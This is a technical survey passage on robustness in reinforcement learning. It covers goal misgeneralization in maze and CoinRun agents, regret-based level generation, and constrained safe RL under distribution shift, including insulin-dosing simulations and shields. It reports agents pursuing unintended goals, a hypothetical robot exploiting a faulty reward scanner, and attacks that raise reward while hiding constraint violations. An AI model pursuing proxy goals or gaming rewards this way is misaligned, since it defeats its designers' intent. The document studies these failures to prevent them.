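In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) work out when such evidence is too weak. A *level* $\theta$ is one configuration of the environment, such as a maze with the cheese in a particular place. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the unintended goal is also best for the true one. It is *$C$-distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the unintended goal has a true return more than $C$ below the best possible. In CoinRun, a level is non-distinguishing if the coin is at the far right, and usually distinguishing if the coin is on a ledge halfway along.

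Let a share $\alpha$ of training levels and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment levels be $C$-distinguishing, let the rest be non-distinguishing, and scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. Write $J_{\text{train}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{use}}(\pi)$ for a policy's average true return over the two sets of levels. The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximizes $J_{\text{train}}$. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, there is a policy $\pi$ that pursues the unintended goal perfectly in deployment and satisfies

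$$J_{\text{train}}(\pi)\ge\max_{\pi'}J_{\text{train}}(\pi')-\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{use}}(\pi)<\max_{\pi'}J_{\text{use}}(\pi')-\beta C$$

The proof uses a policy that pursues the unintended goal everywhere. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.001$, $\beta=1$ and $C=0.5$, it can come within 0.001 of the best training score and still lose more than 0.5 in deployment.

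The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it. A simple calculation also shows that if a policy's average regret in training is at most $\varepsilon$, its average regret on the distinguishing levels is at most $\varepsilon/\alpha$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, this limit is 0.1 when a tenth of the levels are distinguishing. When only one in a thousand is, the limit is 10, which is too large to rule anything out.

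The second theorem replaces average return with worst-case regret. Let $G(\pi;\theta)$ be the regret of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$, and suppose training finds a policy with

$$\max_{\theta}G(\pi;\theta)\le\min_{\pi'}\max_{\theta}G(\pi';\theta)+\varepsilon$$

Then $J_{\text{use}}(\pi)$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, whatever mix of levels the policy meets in use. The proof assumes that the policy can observe the whole level. A single policy can therefore act optimally in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. This means the trained policy's regret is at most $\varepsilon$ in each level, and on average over any mix. If the policy can't observe the whole level, the bound grows by the smallest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve.

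The proof is short because most of the result follows directly from the assumption. Low worst-case regret requires a policy to do well on every level, including the rare ones, all of which it could fail and still be nearly optimal on average. The theorem doesn't provide a method for training such a policy.

Low regret also doesn't guarantee that a policy is worth using. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that comparing a policy's return with the best possible return can't distinguish a merely suboptimal result from a harmful one. They propose comparing the policy's return with the value attained if nobody deploys the agent. If the best return is 0.9 and leaving the robot switched off gives 0.85, a robot with a regret of 0.1 gets a return of 0.8, which is worse than leaving it off.

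Maximizing the worst-case return, as many robust methods do, would not solve the problem. In some mazes, walls block every path to the cheese, so every policy scores zero. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues had an adversary choose levels with the lowest return, unsolvable mazes made up about 80 percent of its choices in most settings, compared with about 18 percent of randomly generated non-distinguishing levels. The resulting policies could not handle ordinary mazes. An unsolvable maze has zero regret, so an adversary that seeks high regret gains nothing by choosing it.

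### Algorithms that look for high regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea on three tasks in which a mouse moves through a 13-by-13 maze.

| Task | True reward | Unintended goal | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reaching the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese away from the corner |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reaching the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish in different places |
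| Keys and Chests | Opening chests, each of which uses up a key | Collect keys | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests |

The classification is approximate, especially in Keys and Chests, where the best order of collection depends on the layout.

Domain randomization draws each training level from a fixed mix. *Prioritised level replay* (PLR) instead keeps a store of 4,096 levels with high estimated regret. In some rounds it generates new levels, runs the policy on them without training, and stores those with the highest regret. In other rounds it trains the policy on stored levels and updates their regret estimates. *ACCEL* also makes 12 small random edits to the levels it has just trained on, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, and stores the results if their regret is high. In the main experiments these edits couldn't turn a non-distinguishing level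 into a distinguishing one, but they could produce many variants of a distinguishing level that ACCEL had already found.

To estimate regret, PLR and ACCEL both need the best possible return in each level. The exact version computes this return with a graph algorithm. That requires a solver written for each task, so the experiments also included a version that estimates it using the highest return the agent had achieved in that level.

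### How many distinguishing levels each method needed

The experimenters varied the share of distinguishing levels in the underlying mix from 0.001 to 10 percent and tested every policy on distinguishing levels. To perform well on these levels, domain randomization needed a share of about 10 percent in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, and about 1 percent in Cheese on a Dish. At a 1 percent share in Cheese in the Corner, every version of PLR and ACCEL learned to go to the cheese. ACCEL with exact regret performed well in all three tasks at every positive share, down to 0.001 percent. The regret-based methods took about twice as long to train because they also had to run the policy on levels that they assessed but did not train on.

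The low scores came from a wrong goal rather than lost skill. The failing policies did well in non-distinguishing levels, and in distinguishing levels they reliably reached the corner or the dish. In Keys and Chests, they collected more keys than they could use.

When the training mix contained no distinguishing levels, PLR and the main version of ACCEL could not find any. A variant of ACCEL whose edits could move the cheese, or change the numbers of keys and chests, created its own distinguishing levels and still learned the right goal. Someone therefore has to make the relevant property variable, even if nobody knows in advance which goals it will separate. The delivery robot, for example, needs a simulator that can change the color of the doors.

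The thresholds of 1 and 10 percent are specific to these tasks. In Cheese on a Dish, the experimenters marked the dish in six channels of the policy's input and the cheese in only one, to make the dish easier to learn. With one channel each, even domain randomization was fairly robust at small shares. Longer training also helped, as the limit of $\varepsilon/\alpha$ would suggest. At a share of 0.1 percent, domain randomization gradually stopped failing after 200 million steps. At lower shares, however, 1.5 billion steps didn't bring it to the level that most regret-based methods reached in 200 million.

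### Where the theorem and the algorithms part

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization, probably because the highest return achieved so far underestimates the best possible return when the agent never does well by chance. Suppose the best possible return is 2.8 in both a distinguishing level and an ordinary one. In the distinguishing level, the policy wastes time on keys, averages 0.9 and has never scored above 1.0. In the ordinary level, it averages 2.0 and once scored 2.8. The estimated regret is therefore 0.8 in the ordinary level but at most 0.1 in the distinguishing level, where the true regret is 1.9.

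| Level | Average | Highest so far | Estimated regret | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishing | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Ordinary | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The algorithm stores the ordinary level and discards the one that would have corrected the policy. ACCEL then edits the ordinary level and stores the variants too, which may be why it did worse here than PLR.

The theorem is still correct in this case. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a version for an imperfect adversary, in which the guarantee weakens in proportion to how far the adversary falls short of the highest regret. An adversary that rates the worst levels as harmless falls so far short that the guarantee is worthless.

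A more direct estimate would come from training a separate policy to do as well as possible in each level. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this takes a lot of computation when each policy needs many steps to learn. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) instead use the runs the algorithm already has, along with the value network, which predicts the return from each state. If the agent happens to reach a state with a high predicted return, a better policy could have gone there deliberately, so the best possible return is probably at least that high. The estimate doesn't require the agent to finish the run successfully.

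Mead and colleagues tested this in mazes where a few levels require the agent to fetch a key and unlock a door. PLR performed very poorly with two older estimates, including one based on the highest return so far. With the new estimate, it beat all the other existing methods. Another method, which builds each maze while the agent explores it, did even better but took about four times as long to train.

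These mazes test whether an agent learns a rarely needed skill, so they don't show that the new estimate prevents goal misgeneralization. The method could even make prevention harder, because it gives a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved. It does this because value networks can overrate impossible levels. In Cheese on a Dish, reaching the dish ends the episode, so a policy that always went to the dish would never solve a distinguishing level. The algorithm would then discard the distinguishing levels, which are the ones it needs.

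### Asking an expert

All these methods need levels that distinguish the two goals before deployment. Without such levels, the agent could ask for help when a situation looks unfamiliar. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one agent with the coin always on the right and an "expert" agent with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels in which the coin had been moved. Whenever a measure of uncertainty passed a threshold, the expert chose the next action.

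Five of the measures used the agent's action probabilities, such as the probability of its most likely action. With each of these, the agent collected more coins than an agent that never asked, but asking at random moments worked significantly better than any of the five. The agent mostly asked at the far right wall, when it had already passed the coin. This makes sense if it had learned to go right, because a coin on a ledge would not make such an agent unsure of its next action. Measuring that uncertainty therefore doesn't reveal whether the goal is uncertain.

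Trinh and colleagues then used an anomaly detector, a model that flags observations unlike those from training. It did about as well as handing over to the expert at random when it used the agent's internal representation of the image, and less well when it used the image itself. To find out how much better the timing could be, they trained two more policies directly on the test levels to decide when to hand over. Both collected more coins than the expert did alone. The policy that received the image handed over on 11.4 percent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other, which received only the first agent's internal representation, handed over on 6.1 percent of steps with the coin present and 13.4 percent without it, mostly near ledges.

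Trinh and colleagues conclude that the first agent's network doesn't represent the coin. The evidence is indirect, because many coins lay on ledges and the second policy may have learned to use ledges as an easier cue. But if the conclusion is right, no method that relies on the agent's internal state can detect that the coin has moved.

Training in altered levels can help even without an expert. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent playing the game of the same name learned to pursue the coin after it continued training in altered levels, with no information about rewards there.

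### If the reward is wrong in rare levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels, but acknowledge that in practice it may not be, since designers are most likely to overlook unusual situations. If the reward is wrong there, searching for high regret could do harm. For example, in one building layout out of 10,000, a faulty scanner might let the robot collect 50 extra points by rolling a parcel back and forth. A robot that delivers parcels as intended would miss those points, so its regret would be far higher in that layout than in any other. ACCEL with exact regret would fill its store with such layouts and train the robot to exploit the scanner. Domain randomization would show the robot a faulty scanner on only one trip in 10,000.

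The method is therefore safest when somebody checks the levels it selects. If the store were full of faulty scanners, the designer would at least see where the reward needs repair. The designer could also treat the reward as uncertain in rare levels, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did for terrain missing from the training map. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping several models that all fit the training data and asking a person when the models disagree. They warn that an agent that acts only when every model agrees can be too cautious.

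### What behavior shows about the goal

A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin isn't pursuing it, but it might have learned one of several other goals, such as going right or going to the end wall. To distinguish between these two, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time, which fits the goal of going right.

The value network trained alongside the policy predicted the highest return just to the left of the wall, and in 950 images the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to its predictions. The two networks had therefore learned different things from the same reward, and a designer who inspected only the value network would have predicted the wrong behavior.

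It can also be hard to say whether a policy pursues any goal at all. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a recorded trajectory $\tau$. One is that an agent was pursuing some reward $R$, and the other is that a fixed rule $d$ with no particular goal produced it:

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here $\eta$ is the prior probability of each reward or rule. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward and the first explanation is more probable on average. In a small grid, this test classified a policy that walked to the goal's old position as goal-directed, and a policy that got stuck as not goal-directed. The test is rarely practical in larger environments, because nobody has a good list of possible goals with their probabilities and the sums become too long to compute.

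Shah and colleagues use a looser definition that doesn't require the policy to represent a goal internally. In the new setting, the policy must be capable of the intended task but behave in a way that fits a different goal. Several goals may fit its behavior equally well, so each new test can rule some out but can't narrow them to one.

Testing an agent on many choices can still make its behavior predictable. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given color and shape in mazes, some on one target and some on two in succession. They then had each agent choose between objects in 276 different pairs. For each agent, they fitted a single score to each object using some of the pairs. In about 90 percent of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose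 more often. Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second, so the latest reward alone doesn't determine what an agent pursues.

Shape usually mattered more than color in these mazes. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in theirs, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time. Designers therefore can't rely on a general rule about which feature a network will prefer. Brown and Young built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, but so far only for these small mazes.

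Reading a policy can reveal a problem before any test, if the policy is in a readable form. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained a decision-tree policy on a grid where the goal and a patch of lava never moved. The tree showed that the agent had learned to solve that one layout, not to look for the goal. When the experimenters moved the goal or the lava, the agent got stuck. The paper presents this as goal misgeneralization, but by Shah and colleagues' definition it looks more like a loss of skill, since a stuck agent isn't competently pursuing any goal.

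## Experiments on safety constraints

The experiments so far mostly evaluated a policy by a single number, such as its return or success rate. The experiments in this section measure both return and safety cost, because a change after training can push the cost over its limit without changing the return.

### Finding the price of a violation

Many algorithms solve the constrained problem with the *Lagrangian method*, which turns the limit into a penalty and adjusts the size of the penalty during training. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, write the problem as

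$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\;J(\pi)-\lambda\left(C(\pi)-d\right)$$

Here $C(\pi)$ is the expected cost, $d$ is the cost budget, and the multiplier $\lambda$ is the price of one unit of cost. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the rewards and costs.
2. Update the policy to raise its return, counting each unit of cost as a loss of $\lambda$.
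3. Raise $\lambda$ if the average cost was above $d$ and lower it if the average was below, but never let it fall below zero.

In the earlier delivery example, the crowded corridor returned 6.36 with 0.1 bumps per trip and the empty route 0.94 with none, against a budget of 0.05. With $\lambda$ at zero, the robot always takes the corridor and exceeds the budget by 0.05. If each round of training changes $\lambda$ by 100 times the excess, $\lambda$ rises by 5 per round and reaches 55 after 11 rounds. The corridor is then worth only 0.86 after the penalty, so the robot switches to the empty route. The bumps stop, $\lambda$ drops to 50, and the robot goes back to the corridor. These updates keep $\lambda$ near the break-even value of about 54, which the designer does not have to calculate. A policy that changes gradually can settle near this value and take the corridor half the time, for an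 average return of 3.65.

That policy uses the whole budget. Liu and colleagues prove that if breaking the limit would allow a higher return, the best permitted policy has an expected cost of exactly $d$. A policy with a lower expected cost could increase its return by mixing in a little of the behavior that breaks the limit, and still meet the limit overall.

The best policy therefore has no margin for change. If people in the corridor start to walk faster and the chance of a bump rises from 10 to 15 percent, the robot's average cost rises from 0.05 to 0.075. The multiplier can't correct this, because it adjusts only during training.

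### When reward hides a violation

Liu and colleagues were early to test this weakness. They trained simulated cars, drones and four-legged "ants" on two tasks. One task rewards the robot for running fast but sets a speed limit, and the other rewards it for running in a large circle but requires it to stay inside a smaller safe zone. They then froze the policies and let an attacker change each observed number by at most 0.05 for the cars and 0.025 for the other robots.

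One attacker chose the errors that led to the action with the highest predicted cost, and another chose those that led to the highest predicted reward. The best permitted policy already has the highest return the limit allows, so an attack that raises its return must break the limit. The table shows the effect of this second attack on ordinary Lagrangian policies and on policies trained under the same attack.

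| Task | Reward, no attack | Reward, attacked | Cost, no attack | Cost, attacked | Reward after training under attack, no attack | Cost after training under attack, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, running | 561 | 625 | 0.2 | 184 | 498 | 0.04 |
| Drone, running | 346 | 359 | 0 | 79 | 226 | 6.6 |
| Ant, running | 703 | 714 | 1.3 | 121 | 596 | 1.6 |
| Car, circling | 447 | 296 | 1.3 | 89 | 275 | 1.7 |
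| Drone, circling | 707 | 122 | 4.6 | 20 | 358 | 2.4 |
| Ant, circling | 187 | 232 | 4.5 | 81 | 123 | 3.0 |

In four of the six tasks the reward rose under attack, so an operator who watched only the reward would have seen an improvement. In the other two it fell sharply, which would have warned the operator. These attacks are probably much more damaging than ordinary sensor noise, because the attacker uses the policy and its value estimates to coordinate the errors.

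Training under attack lowered the cost considerably in every task. Smoothing was less reliable. In the car's circling task, the smoothed policy kept its reward under attack but had a cost of 94, slightly worse than the ordinary policy's 89.

The more recent experiments below change the dynamics rather than the observations. The two robust safe methods that Chen and colleagues include in RobustRLlib also target changes in dynamics, so their good results are not evidence that they would withstand altered observations.

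### One patient in training, nine in testing

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested constrained policies on simulated patients with diabetes. Every five minutes, the policy receives a glucose reading, the amount of insulin still active in the body and information about meals, then recommends an insulin dose and an amount of food. It doesn't observe how sensitive the patient is to insulin or how quickly the patient absorbs it.

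The study covers type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump and type 2 diabetes with and without one, each in children, adolescents and adults. In each of these nine groups, every algorithm trained on patient 1 for 5 million steps and was then tested on patients 2 to 10 without further learning. The main measure is time in range, the percentage of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). A risk index measures how dangerous the high and low glucose levels are. The results are averages over three seeds.

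| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Change in points | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −11.7 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | −12.7 | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | −10.6 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | −10.1 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | −10.4 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
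| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | −8.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | −8.4 | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | +2.0 | 20.3 | 20.0 |

Kwon and colleagues give a time in range above 80 percent and a risk index below 5 as examples of safety requirements. Seven algorithms met both requirements on the training patient and neither on the new patients. CPO's time in range fell by about two and a half hours a day. PCPO had already failed on its training patient, so its small gain on the new patients is not evidence of robustness.

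The seven algorithms enforce their limits in different ways. For example, PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag use a Lagrangian multiplier, while CRPO alternates between raising the reward and lowering the cost. Yet they all scored between 74.1 and 77.7 percent on new patients, so the gap between an algorithm's scores on the training patient and on new patients depends mostly on its score on the training patient. CUP has the second-largest gap but the best score on new patients.

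Kwon and colleagues conclude that enforcing constraints during training has a structural limitation. But all the algorithms also trained each policy on only one patient. Kwon and colleagues argue that this prevents a policy from memorizing many patients' physiology and forces it to learn general dynamics. The opposite seems more likely, since training on one patient doesn't expose a policy to differences between patients, such as the adults' weights, which range from 63 to 111 kilograms. The study reports no policies trained on several patients, so it can't show how much of the gap wider training would close. It also doesn't compare the algorithms with an unconstrained one, which might have lost just as much.

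Differences between patients could also explain some of the gap. If patient 1 is unusually easy to control, even a perfect controller would do worse on the others. Training a specialist policy on each test patient would help estimate regret and separate this effect from poor generalization.

Episode length is a smaller concern. Policies trained on one-day episodes and controlled the new patients for seven days. According to an appendix, the training patient's results also cover seven days, so episode length alone doesn't explain the gap. It could still contribute if small errors build up faster in unfamiliar patients.

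### A shield that forecasts glucose

Kwon and colleagues add a shield to improve safety without retraining. The shield pairs each of the policy's most probable insulin doses with every available meal size and forecasts the patient's glucose for each combination. If the forecast falls below 80 mg/dL or rises above an upper threshold, the shield lowers the probability of that action.

The shield discourages these actions but doesn't forbid them. Suppose the policy assigns a probability of 90 percent to a large dose and 10 percent to no dose, and the forecast for the large dose falls to 74 mg/dL. The mildest penalty in the main experiments multiplies the large dose's weight by $e^{-5}$, or about 0.007, which reduces its probability to about 6 percent.

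The shield raised time in range by up to 14 points. The two largest gains were for type 2 patients with a pump, where PPO-Lag rose from 78.8 to 93.0 percent and CPO from 81.5 to 95.1 percent. For type 1 patients, the eight algorithms gained 4.5 points on average, although CUP and PCPO got slightly worse. For type 2 patients without a pump, the gains ranged from 0.7 to 11.8 points.

Glucose became more variable in five of the 24 combinations of algorithm and diabetes type. The three clear cases were PPO-Lag, RCPO and TRPO-Lag for patients without a pump, where the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) rose by 4.4 to 5.5 points. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to the emergency carbohydrates that the shield recommends when glucose gets too low. The detailed results fit this explanation, since in all three cases the shield reduced low readings but increased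 high ones.

With CPO on type 1 patients, a simpler shield with fixed rules and no forecast cut low-glucose events from 12.4 to 1.8 percent but increased high-glucose events from 0.3 to 7.1 percent. The forecasting shield left more low-glucose events, at 5.5 percent, but almost no high-glucose events. It had the better overall risk index, although a doctor mainly worried about low glucose might still prefer the simpler shield.

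This comparison doesn't isolate the value of forecasting, because the forecasting shield has fixed rules of its own. For example, it discourages all but the two smallest dose settings whenever glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL. To measure what the forecast adds, an experimenter would have to test the same rules without it.

The shield also has a theoretical guarantee. If, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the forecast never overestimates glucose by more than $\varepsilon$ over its whole length, then an action whose forecast stays above $70+\varepsilon$ keeps real glucose above 70 with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The shield's threshold of 80 leaves a margin of 10 mg/dL.

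This margin is well above the average error of 2.8 mg/dL in the main forecasting test. But in a separate test on unseen data, the average error ranged from 8 mg/dL for adults with type 2 diabetes to 30 mg/dL for children with type 1. It exceeded 10 mg/dL in five of the nine groups, so large overestimates are probably common in those groups and the theorem offers little protection. Adjusting the forecast to each patient reduced the error by only 1 to 10 percent.

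The size of the benefit is uncertain too. In the main results, CPO gained an average of 7.8 points across the three types of diabetes. In a later experiment that pooled the three types, it gained only 3.5 points, even when patients followed every recommendation. When patients followed only half, the eight algorithms gained between 1.9 and 5.0 points. The shield also made evaluating CPO about 33 times slower, which matters less for a system that makes a decision every five minutes than it would for a robot.

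In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) handle unreliable forecasts by using *conformal prediction* to set the margin from recent errors. After 99 forecasts, for example, the 90th smallest error gives a margin that should cover the next error with probability 0.9. This holds only if the next error comes from the same conditions as the earlier ones, so their shield uses an adaptive version that keeps updating the margin.

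*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) tightens the shield before the environment changes. The method forecasts the size of the coming change, and if it exceeds the largest changes from which the agent has recovered safely, the shield allows only less risky actions. In a simulated highway merge, the method reduced violations mainly in the period shortly after the traffic changed. The traffic had a 50 percent chance of changing at every step, which leaves a learning agent very little time to adapt, so the result is better evidence that caution reduces violations than that the method estimates recovery accurately.

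### Penalizing actions on which simulators disagree

A shield acts after training, but a designer can also build a safety margin into the training. Domain randomization alone doesn't do this, because it usually enforces the limit on average across the simulated environments. For example, a delivery robot might never bump into anyone on nine simulated floors but average 0.4 bumps per trip on a tenth. Its overall average of 0.04 meets a limit of 0.05, but in a building where every floor is like the tenth, it would average eight times the limit.

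As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, start from a bound on the real cost:

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi)\le C_{\text{sim}}(\pi)+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\bar D$$

$C_{\text{sim}}$ is the average cost across the simulators. $\bar D$ is the average distance between simulated and real next states, measured by how far the simulated outcomes would have to move to match the real ones. $L$ limits how much the expected future cost can change per unit of distance. An error of one millimetre is small under this distance, unlike under the total variation distance in the simulation lemma.

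Suppose that only the robot's position matters, that moving it by one metre changes its expected future bumps by at most 0.1, and that $\gamma=0.99$. If the simulated cost is 0.03 and the average error is one millimetre per step, the real cost is at most 0.04, within the budget of 0.05. If the error is one centimetre, the bound rises to 0.13 and no longer guarantees safety.

The designer can't compute $\bar D$ without data from the real robot, so SPiDR estimates it from differences between simulators' predictions. At each training step, it gives the same state and action to several simulators with different physical parameters. It then sums the variances of the predicted next positions, speeds and other state variables, and adds a multiple of this total to the safety cost. If a fast turn has a total variance of 0.01 and the multiplier is 2, the turn adds 0.02 to the safety cost even if no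 simulated robot hits anyone. A budget of 0.05 then allows at most two such turns per trip.

A theorem guarantees that the resulting policy meets the real limit if the penalty is large enough to cover the true discrepancy between the simulators and reality. But simulators can agree and all be wrong. If none of them models worn tyres, they may predict the same turn, and the penalty will be close to zero where the robot is about to slide. Ensembles of reward models have the same weakness. Choosing a safe multiplier for the penalty also requires some idea of how far the simulators are from reality.

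SPiDR nevertheless kept the average cost within the budget on two physical robots, a fast remote-controlled car and a four-legged Unitree Go1. The experimenters trained every policy only in simulation, then ran five trials with the car and ten with the Go1. Policies trained using domain randomization with the same limit stayed within it in simulation but far exceeded it on both robots. The Go1 result held with a second learning algorithm.

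SPiDR also completed every Go1 trial without a fall, while RAMU, a competing robust method, followed its commands in only 12 percent of trials. RAMU ran with its default settings, so tuning might have narrowed the difference. Ten successes in ten trials are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 28 percent, by the formula used earlier for training seeds.

Chen and colleagues later tested SPiDR alongside other methods in simulation. In the drawer-opening comparison described earlier, SPiDR stayed within the cost limit in 84 percent of episodes, while domain randomization got the same task score but never stayed within the limit. This is only weak evidence for SPiDR's penalty, because the benchmark compares constrained methods with unconstrained ones, and the domain-randomized policy appears to have trained without the cost limit. The real-robot experiments test the penalty more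 fairly because both methods had a cost limit.

In a second test, on a simulated humanoid robot, the two policies with the best task scores survived only about a quarter of episodes when their commands arrived late. SPiDR was the most consistent of the five methods across the two tasks.

### When the cost function is wrong

A cost function can be as badly designed as a reward. Constrained training raises the return by any means the cost function permits, so it penalizes a harm only if the cost or the reward includes it. If the delivery robot's cost function counts bumps but not near misses, the robot incurs no cost for passing close to people at full speed.

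A safety constraint can cover the right harm and still permit too much of it. In the diabetes study by Kwon and colleagues, a steady glucose level of 50 mg/dL, which the study classes as severely low, has a risk cost of about 1.19 per five-minute step. The cost limit in training was 100, and each episode lasted one day. If the limit applies to the plain sum of these costs, a patient could spend about seven hours a day at 50 mg/dL without exceeding it. A trained policy may well avoid this because the reward also penalizes low glucose, but the constraint alone would not prevent it.

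Kwon and colleagues partly guard against such errors by grading policies with standard clinical measures instead of the training cost. A more direct test would be to train policies on a deliberately flawed cost and grade them on a better one, as in the experiments on flawed rewards.

A limit can also apply to the wrong statistic. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that limiting the average cost is not the same as limiting the probability of a violation. Suppose a robot has two bumps on 4 percent of its trips and none on the rest. It averages 0.08 bumps per trip, which exceeds a budget of 0.05, but it meets a requirement that at most 5 percent of trips include a bump.

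The method can enforce either kind of limit. At each update, it considers only changes that are estimated to keep the policy safe or make it safer, and looks for the one closest to the change that would improve performance fastest. In theory, with enough episodes per update, the method limits violations throughout training, apart from those caused by any bias in the estimates.

The number of episodes that the theorem gives as sufficient can be enormous. It is about three billion per update for a network with 10,000 parameters, gradient estimates between −1 and 1, an error tolerance of 0.01 and a 1 percent chance of failure per update. Mestres and colleagues transferred policies from simulation to a humanoid robot and a small drone, but they acknowledge that the practical version doesn't meet all the theorem's assumptions.

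### What caution costs

A designer who expects conditions to change can train with a smaller budget than the real one. If the delivery robot trains with a budget of 0.03 bumps instead of 0.05, it takes the corridor on 30 percent of trips instead of 50, and its return falls from 3.65 to 2.57. But it stays within the real budget until the chance of a bump in the corridor exceeds about 17 percent, instead of 10. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely such a change is and how much harm a bump does.

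Training policies under Liu and colleagues' reward-raising observation attack helped protect them against observation attacks but lowered their reward when there was no attack. They then earned 11 to 49 percent less reward than ordinary constrained policies. The loss was smallest for the car in the running task and largest for the drone in the circling task.

SPiDR's theorem doesn't limit the loss of return. If the simulators predict different outcomes for a rewarding maneuver, a policy may avoid it even though it is safe in reality. On the Go1, though, reward fell about as much between simulation and reality with SPiDR as with domain randomization. On the race car, SPiDR achieved a higher return than domain randomization, because the domain-randomized policies often drove too fast and overshot the target.

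## Experiments with fixed datasets

An offline learner's mistakes depend on what the dataset contains and on how the algorithm treats actions missing from it. Researchers study these mistakes by altering the dataset before training, or by freezing a policy trained offline and changing its environment.

### Why a learner favors actions it has never seen

Many offline algorithms build on *Q-learning*, which estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action. This is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. Each update moves the estimate for a recorded step towards

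$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

A learner trained on fixed data tends to overestimate actions missing from the data because it takes the maximum over its value estimates. Suppose the delivery robot reaches a junction where it can take ten headings, but the logs contain only one of them. That heading is worth 5, and the learner estimates it correctly. The other nine are each worth 3, and the network's estimates of them are unbiased, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 2. There is a 79 percent chance that at least one of these nine estimates exceeds 5, and the highest of them averages about 6. The learner therefore usually picks a heading that is not in the logs, with an estimated value of about 6 and a true value of 3. Taking the maximum selects the estimate with the largest positive error, as happens when an experimenter reports the best of twenty hyperparameter settings.

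The error then spreads to earlier steps. With a reward of −0.1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the step before the junction gets a value of 5.84 instead of 4.85. Nothing corrects this error offline, as with the earlier shortcut through the mail room.

### Keeping the policy close to the data

*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL) lowers the estimates for actions outside the data. For each recorded state, it adds a penalty to the loss that training minimizes:

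$$\alpha\left[\log\sum_{a}e^{Q(s,a)}-Q(s,a_{\text{data}})\right]$$

The first term depends mostly on the highest estimates, so minimizing it pushes those down, while the second term pushes the recorded action's estimate up. If a recorded action is estimated at 5 and an unseen one at 6, one gradient step of size 1 on this penalty with $\alpha=1$ moves the estimates to 5.73 and 5.27, so the recorded action now ranks higher. The ordinary updates pull the recorded action's estimate back towards its observed results, but the unseen action has no results to pull its estimate back up.

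*Implicit Q-learning* (IQL) avoids evaluating unseen actions altogether. In the formulas given by He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption*, it fits a state value $V(s)$ to the estimates for recorded actions by minimizing

$$\left|\tau-\mathbb{1}(u<0)\right|u^2,\qquad u=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}(u<0)$ is 1 if $u$ is negative and 0 otherwise. With $\tau$ above 0.5, the loss is larger when $V$ is too low than when it is too high, so $V$ ends up close to the value of the better recorded actions. If the logs contain two actions equally often, with values 2 and 5, $V$ is 3.5 for $\tau=0.5$ and 4.7 for $\tau=0.9$. IQL uses $V(s')$ in place of the maximum in the update. It then trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with a high $Q-V$.

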